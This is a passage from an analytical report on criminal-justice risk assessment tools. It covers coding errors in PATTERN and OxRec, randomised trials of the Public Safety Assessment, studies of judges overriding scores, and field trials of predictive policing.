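COMPAS has an AUC of roughly 0.7, which is typical of the six pretrial tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of nine sentencing tools, whose AUCs ranged from 0.42, worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the AUCs ranged only from 0.57 to 0.75, so the extremes are probably partly due to chance. An older analysis that combined 68 studies from 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for any offence, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences.

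These figures are high enough for sorting people into broad groups but too low for predicting with confidence what one person will do. They come from published studies, which may not cover the counties that test least.

The shortage of calibration results is more serious for anyone worried about installation errors, because a programming error that doubled everyone's predicted risk would not change the AUC. Two government tools show how long such errors can last.

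### PATTERN: specialists in a hurry

The US federal prison system uses a tool called PATTERN to classify prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Only prisoners rated minimum or low risk can earn time credits towards an earlier move out of prison. Congress required the tool in the First Step Act of December 2018, which gave the Justice Department 210 days to produce it. A government shutdown used up part of that time, and the department did not hire the developers until April 2019. It released the tool that July, and prisons began scoring people with a revised version in January 2020.

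Three specialists built PATTERN for the Justice Department from the records of about 223,000 released prisoners. A legally required committee of experts questioned them at length and recommended changes, and the department held two public sessions. But it did not hire independent consultants to review the data and code until August 2020, seven months after scoring began.

The consultants soon found errors. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), three scoring tables had the wrong points and one boundary between risk levels was in the wrong place. In the violence scale for women, the points for criminal history ran up to 20 instead of 10. A hypothetical 55-year-old woman's score shows how much that could matter. The example omits items that add no points.

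| Item on the violence scale | Her record | Correct points | Points on the faulty sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| Criminal history score | 13 or more | 10 | 20 |
| Current offence violent | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier violence | Minor, 5 to 10 years ago | 3 | 3 |
| Drug treatment | No need | −3 | −3 |
| Education | High school degree | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | 12 | 22 |
| Risk level | | Low | Medium |

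Her score for general reoffending is also low. But the prison uses the higher of the two levels, so the printing error alone would stop her from earning credits.

Other errors were in the data the developers used to calculate the weights. They had used people's ages on release, while prisons use their ages on the day of the assessment. They had also counted joining a programme as finishing it, and each day in a prison factory job as a separate work programme. When the consultants corrected these variables and reran the same statistical procedure, 37 of the 60 weights changed. About 11% of men and 10% of women moved to a different risk level. Compared with the tool in use, the corrected version moved 2,893 people from above the line for earning credits to below it, and 2,585 from below to above.

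The error did not show in the AUCs, which were 0.77 to 0.79 for the four scales before the correction and 0.75 to 0.79 for the corrected version. The earlier AUCs also came from an analysis that used the correct scoring tables, so they were for a slightly different tool from the one prisons were using.

The department fixed the scoring tables quickly but took longer to fix the weights. In its review, it first promised to reassess 14,170 prisoners. It later reduced this to the 1,745 affected by the scoring errors, because the attorney general had not approved the new weights. According to Michigan Public (2022), the department was preparing to introduce the corrected version in May 2022, more than two years after scoring began. WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022) reported that thousands of people might still be in prison because of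 the tool's flaws. Prisoners probably lost fewer credits to the early errors than they otherwise would have, because the pandemic had stopped many of the programmes that earned credits. But prisons also used the scores during the pandemic to help decide who could move to home confinement.

Ease of integration does not explain these errors. The department skipped an independent check of the code and scoring sheets, most likely because of the deadline. There were obstacles, including an expert committee, but the committee focused on the design, such as which factors to include and how they affected racial disparities. A typing error in a points table is easy to miss in such a discussion.

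Easier integration would have helped the prisons in one respect, because staff at first filled in the forms by hand. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found that more than 20% of prisoners had a recorded risk level that differed from the one a computer calculated from their files. That is about twice the share affected by the faulty weights. Staff made the most mistakes on complicated items, such as disciplinary reports. The prison system automated the scoring in August 2021, which made it more reliable, faster and cheaper. But if a weight is wrong, automated scoring applies it to every prisoner.

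The second review also tested PATTERN for racial differences by comparing people of different groups who had the same score, as Flores and colleagues had done for COMPAS. It found a statistically significant difference in 28 of 48 tests. The general scales overpredicted reoffending by Black women by 6% to 7% relative to white women, and underpredicted it for Native Americans by 12% to 15%. They showed no significant difference for Black men released in 2014 and 2015, but overpredicted reoffending by 2% for those released in 2016 and by 3% for those released in 2017. These faults come from the tool's design, so correcting its installation did not remove them. The department said the corrected version "will neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues".

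### OxRec: a validated tool with its formulas swapped

The Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec for more than seven years before anyone noticed that it had installed it wrongly. Probation officers use OxRec about 43,500 times a year when they advise prosecutors and judges. Thirteen facts about a person, such as age, work and drug use, produce a percentage risk of reoffending and a label of low, medium or high. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), examined the program code and found three faults, all dating from the tool's introduction in 2018:

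- The program used the formula for prisoners on people who were not prisoners, and the other way round.
- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they ended up with the right formula by accident.
- The weight for drug problems in the general reoffending score was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The service had also removed two original inputs. It dropped migration background to avoid discrimination and gave everyone 30.75% of the points for being a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had been migrants. It dropped severe mental illness because it lacked the data, and the program scored everyone as having none. People with psychosis therefore received scores that were too low.

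To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the intended formula and the one in use. The formula in use put 14.4% of combinations in too low a category for general reoffending and 6.7% in too high a one. For violent reoffending, the figures were 4.2% and 1.7%. The inspectorate estimates that 21% of cases were affected, which matches the sum of the two figures for general reoffending.

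Because the simulation gives rare combinations of answers as much weight as common ones, the true share among Dutch clients could be higher or lower than that estimate. Most errors in the simulation were underestimates, but the swap raises the scores of people who were never in prison, so a caseload with many such people could contain more overestimates than underestimates.

OxRec had passed local validation, the test that critics of easy integration most often ask for. Before introducing it, the service had the developers validate it on 15,401 Dutch people. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden, and the tool greatly overestimated reoffending, so the developers scaled all its predictions down. The validation was worthwhile, but it tested the developers' formula, not the software that probation officers would use. The missing step was to enter invented cases into the finished program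 and compare the results with the published formula. One case of a person who had never been in prison would probably have revealed the swap. Counties that build their own software for the Public Safety Assessment have to run 200 such cases.

The service uses three other tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate found no programming faults in them, but two had never been validated on Dutch offenders, and the third had been validated on data from 1995 to 2002.

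Ease of integration is a more plausible cause here than with PATTERN, though only a partial one. The service could adapt a published foreign formula with little effort. It kept weights calculated from Swedish prisoners of 2001 to 2009 but changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs, so that looking after children, for example, counted as having a job. Recalculating the weights on Dutch data would have dealt properly with the missing inputs and new definitions, and after 2018 the service had tens of thousands of its own cases a year to use for this. But a team that builds its own model can also swap two formulas by mistake, as happened here. The inspectorate blames a lack of control over the tools, since nobody in the three probation organisations had overall responsibility for maintaining them. Officers could not easily have spotted the error, because the program did not show them the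 weights and they often never learn whether a client reoffends.

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score in OxRec could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate points out that this reply weakens the case for using the score, because Dutch equality standards allow such a variable only if it substantially improves the tool. It says the same standards apply to income, and that the service took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination in the five years after the warning.

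The inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response, says the service intends to bring the tool back after a full check of the software. In the meantime, officers can have a colleague review their advice. The ministry regrets the errors but says nobody can now establish which past advice was changed by them, because each report also rested on an officer's judgment and nobody can reconstruct what the officer would have concluded with the correct score.

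## Trials and natural experiments on people who are given scores

A randomised trial can show how a score changes decisions across a group of cases, because officials see the score in some cases and not in others. Natural experiments rely instead on a policy change or on chance in which judge hears a case. Both also test the common reassurance that a human makes the final decision.

### The Dane County trial

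*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes what seems to have been the first randomised trial of a risk assessment tool in real court decisions, run in Dane County. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff scored every defendant with the PSA. The commissioner received the PSA printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. In every case the commissioner also had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

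Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They reduced the county's recommendations to two options, a signature bond or cash bail. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds ordered | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
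| Cash bail ordered when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail ordered when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The commissioner's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when he could not see it and in about 25% when he could. Agreement rose by 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about four points. The printout moved some people towards cash bail and others away from it, and these effects cancelled out.

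It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this because the number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. Suppose that number is 700 of every 1,000, and the commissioner gives signature bonds to 550 of those 700 without the printout and 560 with it. The printout has then prevented ten needless cash bails per 1,000 people. Nobody can observe the true number, but the answer would still be ten if it were 650 or 750. The opposite error, giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, can be counted directly from the records.

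Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether judged by missed hearings, new crime or violent crime. The commissioner also did not get noticeably better at knowing when to overrule the recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues found hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-scoring men. The commissioner set cash bail for 21% of women without the printout and 16% with it, but a gap of that size among 400 women could easily be due to chance.

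The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar result. It found moderate changes in decisions. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the printout and 58% when he did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28% of people in the printout group and 27% in the other group were arrested for a new offence before their case ended. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

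Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The PSA may have ranked people poorly in Dane County, where the share who missed court rose only modestly with the score. Bail may also do little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on one kind of bond but not on the other, so even a perfect tool could have improved few outcomes.

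Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA caused no harm, and nothing measurable got worse on average. But people with high scores faced cash bail more often, and if the scores predicted little in Dane County, some of them faced it without good reason. The county learned this only in January 2024, more than six years after it adopted the tool, even though it had agreed to an unusually careful test from the start.

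### How far the trial's result travels

The commissioner saw the printout in only half of his cases, which may have affected how he used it. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) point out that people like to decide consistently. A judge who often has to decide without a score may ignore it when it appears. He may also tire of a tool that flags too many people, or stop trusting one whose mistakes he sees. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate these responses and found that the measured effect can depend on how many cases include a score. The PSA might therefore have more influence in a court that uses it every day. To find out, researchers would have to vary the share of scored cases across judges.

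A second trial, in Utah, shows that the PSA's effect depends heavily on the judges. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests. The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, whereas Dane County's commissioner was more lenient. They released 18% of people without cash bail when they did not see the PSA and 24% when they did. Agreement with the recommendation rose by six percentage points, almost the same as in Dane County, but mostly because decisions moved towards release. The published percentages imply that about 16% of people were rearrested within two years in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

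In both places, showing judges the recommendation moved their decisions slightly towards it. The same tool can therefore make one court slightly more lenient and have no overall effect on another. The direction of the effect depends on what local judges were doing before, so a county can't predict it from a vendor's accuracy figures.

### The tool, or a language model, without the judge

No defendant in Dane County had bail set by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. Even at the favourable end of that range, following every recommendation would have led to many more needless cash bails than the commissioner's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. It would not clearly have reduced the number of released people who went on to offend. For violent crime, the commissioner's own decisions were better if a needless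 cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any of the weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

This harshness came partly from the framework Dane County chose for turning scores into recommendations. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the commissioner ordered it for about 25%. A more lenient framework would have produced fewer needless cash bails from the same scores but missed more offenders.

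Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge and to order cash bail if the risks were "too high". It was also harsher than the commissioner, and it made more wrong decisions overall. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so the result is poor evidence about what those models would do. But using a stronger model would not change what the test left out. Llama 3 received a criminal record without the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, and the prompt did not specify how much risk was too much. An official who types a defendant's record into a chatbot today leaves out the same information.

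In Dane County, then, having a human decide was a safeguard against harsh recommendations because the commissioner often disagreed with the tool.

### Kentucky: the recommendation matters more than the prediction

Kentucky's judges already had a risk prediction for each defendant when, in June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone rated low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

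She compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% in the first group relative to the second. The rise was about 40% when she compared only people close to the line between moderate and high risk, who had nearly identical scores but different recommendations.

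The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so some of the rise could have come from judges who used to ignore them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the predictions in about 80% of cases, and puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40% for borderline defendants. She also checked people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. The prediction gave judges no new information about them, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

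Her explanation is that judges can deflect some of the blame by pointing to the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime. This matters for human oversight, because a judge who follows advice for protection is not checking it. The table that turns scores into recommendations can affect decisions even though it looks like an administrative detail, which matters for counties that copy a template when they adopt a tool. In Kentucky, the advice changed decisions even where judges already had the scores.

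Other evidence suggests that the practical effect was smaller than these percentages imply. Megan Stevenson studied the same policy in 2018 and found a clear change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released. Over time the judges moved back towards their old habits.

### Virginia: judges with other aims

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing for nonviolent felonies, recommending that judges divert the lowest-risk people from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for that recommendation. Those just below it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score influenced sentencing, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the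 people recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. High-scoring people received longer sentences and low-scoring people shorter ones, which should have cut crime if the scores gave judges new information. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The journal version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

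Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so nearly every risk assessment tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Compared with older defendants, young people became four percentage points more likely to be locked up after the tool was introduced, and their sentences became 12% longer. In simulations where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%.

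Judges were therefore protecting young defendants from the tool. A legislature that wanted only to prevent crime would count this as a failure, but someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old would call it good judgment about something the score leaves out.

Judges were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase for sentence lengths. Disparities did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

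Virginia also introduced a tool for sex offences, which allowed longer sentences for high-risk offenders but did not recommend shorter ones for anyone else. Sentences and imprisonment still fell on average. One possible reason, similar to Albright's account of Kentucky, is that low scores protected judges from blame for leniency. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than needlessly jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The state had introduced the tool to lengthen sentences, so a test of its accuracy would not have predicted this result.

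### When judges overrule the score

Disagreement with a tool is useful only if the judge is right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges were right when they disagreed with a pretrial tool. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt one.

Each judge was compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 70% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 70% with the lowest scores. If that group would miss court or be rearrested less often than the people the judge released, the judge's overrides have made outcomes worse.

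Judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so how those people would have behaved if released is unknown. But cases reached judges more or less at random, so comparing low-scoring defendants under different judges helps estimate it. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of low-scoring people see misconduct in 10% of them, and judges who release 90% see it in 11%. Extending this trend suggests that releasing them all would lead to misconduct in about 12%.

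On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the journal version.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance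 to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cited mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the human did better than the tool, partly because the studies compared different things. The Dane County recommendations called for cash bail far more often than the commissioner did, so their threshold worsened their results. Angelova and colleagues excluded the threshold and measured only how well each side ranked people. A judge can rank defendants poorly and still protect them from recommendations that are too harsh.

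For oversight, the variation among judges matters more than the average. Letting judges overrule the tool helped with about one judge in ten and did harm with most of the rest. The judges whose overrides helped were similar to the others in demographics, politics and experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court could identify them by checking the results of their past overrides, but this requires many randomly assigned cases, so a small county could not do it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at only 62 judges, so the description of the best tenth is tentative.

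### Why simulated gains did not arrive

Much of the optimism about bail algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases in New York City and simulated letting it choose whom to jail. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the model could have cut crime, which here mainly meant missing court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could have done either while reducing racial disparities.

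The study also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk when they could have started with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it left out their day-to-day inconsistency.

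No trial or natural experiment described here has found gains of that size. The simulation let the model decide, while real judges make the final decision and often disagree with the model. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also reflect aims other than predicting risk. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction mistakes, since reluctance to lock up young people probably affects bail as well as sentencing. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law limits what judges may consider there, but judges may still be lenient toward young defendants out of habit.

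The tools also differ, because the New York model was built for that city from its own records, while most counties use a short formula from elsewhere. In Dane County, that formula only weakly separated high-risk from low-risk people. The simulated choice was also between jail and release, whereas a Dane County commissioner chooses a type of bond. Many people can pay the bond, and the choice of type seems to change few people's behaviour.

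According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same New York data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions with a model's only where those mistakes occurred did better than leaving every decision to judges. The results of replacing every decision depended on how much weight one gave each kind of error.

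### Laboratory studies of human review

Experiments can isolate the effect of a score by giving people otherwise identical information. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that people given algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) compared volunteers who saw a risk score with others who did not. Those who saw the score were more accurate, but still did significantly worse than the score alone. The score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants it affected the two groups differently. Participants also could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the tool's. That weakens human review as a safeguard, since a reviewer has to know when to trust the score.

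These participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, whereas judges have more experience and information. But the participants' behaviour resembles what Angelova and colleagues found among working judges. People did not always follow the score, and when they departed from it, their predictions usually got worse.

Some designers try to improve review by adding friction at the moment of decision, for example by making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people used AI suggestions to choose ingredients for lower-carbohydrate meals. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. Together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than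 when they saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. People disliked the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy hard thinking.

Another experiment suggests that an easy tool can make people less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Those with the lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. He concludes that people and AI may sometimes perform best together when the AI is worse. A court could hardly justify choosing a worse tool, but it could tell judges how often their tool is wrong.

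Requiring officials to write down a decision before seeing a machine's advice may not help in court. The step protects against following a machine too readily, but judges who receive risk scores mostly make the opposite mistake. A commissioner who had to commit first might move towards the PSA's recommendation even less often than he does now. The step seems better suited to chatbots and AI agents, which give arguments as well as answers. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, expert analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time.

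Keeping an official's first answer on file would also be useful with risk scores, because it would show what the official thought before seeing the score. With such records, the Dutch ministry could have identified the cases in which a faulty score changed an officer's advice.

### What small average effects mean for the argument

Wider reviews also find limited effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that effects on bail and sentencing have been "at most modest". They describe a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and others, in which risk assessment tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). In a place that locks up 20% of defendants, the first figure would mean a fall to about 14%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak. A separate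 review of 21 articles found little sign that tools changed racial disparities.

Some places report better results after adopting a tool, but they usually changed several things at once. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, introduced the PSA in 2014 and also trained its magistrates and judges in the standards for release. In *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, Arnold Ventures reports less use of money bail and no rise in missed hearings or new crime. These findings come from a study of more than 60,000 people by the research organisation MDRC, *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* by Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), which measured the combined effects of the PSA and the related policy changes. The study is good evidence that a county can release more people safely, but it cannot show how much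 the score contributed.

If judges mostly decide as they did before they had scores, a tool that is easy to integrate can do neither as much harm as critics fear nor as much good as supporters expect.

In Dane County, showing judges the printout raised the chance of cash bail by about eight percentage points for people with a cash bail recommendation and lowered it by three or four for people with a signature bond recommendation. A defendant wrongly given a cash bail recommendation instead of a signature bond one would therefore have been about 12 points more likely to face cash bail. A software fault that did this to 10% of defendants would lead to cash bail for roughly 1.2 in every 100, or about 60 people a year in a county with 5,000 hearings. The court's overall rate of cash bail would hardly change, and an equal number of errors in the other direction would hide the problem completely.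 Across a state that shared the faulty software, the fault could affect thousands of people.

The small average effects also come from settings where judges could ignore the score. In federal prisons, a person's PATTERN level largely determines whether they can use time credits to move out of prison earlier. Dane County's own pretrial office usually applied supervision levels automatically. A faulty score can have its full effect in decisions like these, which the trial's main results do not measure.

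To get larger benefits, a court would have to make its judges follow the tool more closely. That would be worth doing if the model were as good as the one in the New York simulation. But if nobody has tested the tool locally, it would remove judges' disagreements with it, which now limit the harm it can cause.

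## Field trials and reviews of predictive policing

Researchers have run several randomised trials of forecasts of where crime will happen. They have used weaker tests for forecasts that pick out people who seem likely to shoot someone, be shot or carry drugs, although a mistake in these forecasts affects a named person.

### How a crime report becomes a box on a map

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method behind PredPol. The software divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and gives each one a risk:

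risk = μ + the sum, over past crimes in that square, of θω*e*^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's usual daily rate of crime, θ is the number of further crimes that each crime tends to set off nearby, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.2. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.016, so the square's risk is 0.036 and it ranks above a square with a usual rate of 0.03 and no recent crime. Five days after the burglary, the extra risk has fallen to 0.007 and the total to 0.027, so the other square ranks higher again.

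Integration took little work. A program on the police records server sent new crime reports to the cloud every hour, and at 4 a.m. the software used the past 365 days of data to re-estimate the risks. Commanders logged in through a web page, printed a map of the top 20 squares and handed it out at roll call. Crime analysts in Los Angeles had been spending an hour and a half to two hours a day choosing squares by hand.

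### Los Angeles and Kent

In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, an analyst and the software each marked boxes on a map every day, and officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They visited the boxes when they had time and chose what to do there. The trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013. In a 58-day trial in Kent, England, an analyst and the software also made predictions, but nobody sent officers to the boxes, so the trial tested only the accuracy of the predictions.

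| Division | Land inside boxes | Crimes inside software's boxes | Crimes inside analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent (no patrols) | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent (no patrols) | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles (map not in use) | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles (map in use) | 1.32% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Foothill, Los Angeles (map in use) | 0.38% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
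| North Hollywood, Los Angeles (map in use) | 0.69% | 3.4% | 1.6% |

The software outperformed the analyst everywhere, though the analyst was a fairly weak comparison in Los Angeles. The Southwest analyst chose locations based on recent crimes and did no better than a simple count of the past week's crimes. The software mostly chose the same places, with 97% of its boxes unchanged from one day to the next and 62% still there a month later. Mohler and colleagues compared the software with maps of the past three and seven days, but not with a simple map of the full year of data it used. Some of its advantage may come from that longer record, which a department could map without buying anything.

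The best-known result is that patrols guided by the software cut crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues based that figure on a comparison of days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, not on the random assignment. They estimated one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. But officers visited the boxes only when they were free, and they are less free on days with a lot of crime. High-crime days would therefore have less patrol time in the boxes even if the patrols did nothing. The margin of error for the 7.4% figure is also wide, from about 1% to 14%.

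Because days were randomly assigned, the crime counts can be compared directly. Foothill had 346 target crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. These counts don't show a benefit from the software, though they can't rule out a small one. The estimated effect per minute of patrol was about twice as large for the software as for the analyst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's 7.4% reduction is relative to no patrols in the boxes at all, but CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime programmes, describes it as a significant improvement over the analyst's patrols.

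Mohler and his co-author Jeffrey Brantingham founded PredPol, three more of the seven authors sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The authors disclosed the company ties, and the published tables are detailed enough for a reader to find the problems above, but the same people designed the product, ran the test and chose which result to put first.

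### Shreveport and Philadelphia

The research organisation RAND ran a predictive policing trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, compares police districts that used forecasts with districts that did not. According to *Micro Places*, a summary from the university crime policy centre CEBCP, the forecasts used past crimes, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder to identify small areas at higher risk of property crime each month. Special operations officers then concentrated on those areas.

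NCJRS (2014), the US Justice Department's research library, reports that the districts used the forecasts as planned but that there was no statistical evidence of a larger fall in crime. This result does not show that the forecasts failed, because a trial with only six districts could have missed a modest benefit.

In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In the first group, the only change was that officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call. Districts in the second group also dedicated a marked patrol car to those areas, and districts in the third dedicated an unmarked car with plain-clothes officers. The fourth group policed as usual without the software. The trial ran for three months on property crime and three months on violent crime.

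Only the marked cars seemed to help. Property crime in the predicted areas was 31% lower than expected during the patrols and 40% lower in the following eight hours. These reductions were statistically uncertain because so few crimes happen in such small areas over three months, and they were probably too small to change a district's total. Telling officers about the forecasts had no measurable benefit. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)* reports that violent crime rose significantly in the districts that tried this, compared with the control group, though the counts were again tiny.

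Giving officers a printed map at roll call is the easiest way to integrate a forecast, but it had no useful effect in the Philadelphia trial. The version that may have worked needed a marked car and a crew for every shift. The trial also had no group in which marked cars visited hot spots chosen without the software, so it can't show whether the software added anything to the effect of the cars. The Pittsburgh field study of violent crime leaves a similar doubt. It found that patrols at predicted hot spots prevented some serious violence, but police have long known that hot spot patrols can do that.

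### Who gets arrested

Simulations of Oakland had suggested that such software could concentrate patrols in minority neighbourhoods. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) looked for racial bias in the Los Angeles trial by comparing arrests on days when the software chose the patrol areas with arrests on days when analysts did. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly. More arrests occurred in the areas the software chose, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there.

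Two of the paper's three authors founded PredPol. The comparison is also narrower than the title suggests. The analysts worked from the same police records as the software, so if those records were skewed, their map and the software's could have led to equally skewed arrests. The maps alternated at random over months, which left little chance for a feedback loop to build up under one of them.

Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) examined a large US jurisdiction where police routinely used prediction boxes. She compared similar areas with and without boxes by using quirks in how the policy placed them. The extra police presence reduced serious crime but had a disproportionate racial effect on arrests, including arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have a lot of discretion. Both studies could be right, because software might be no more biased than an analyst with the same records,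 while sending more police to a neighbourhood by either method leads to more arrests of the people who live or drive there.

### What happened to PredPol

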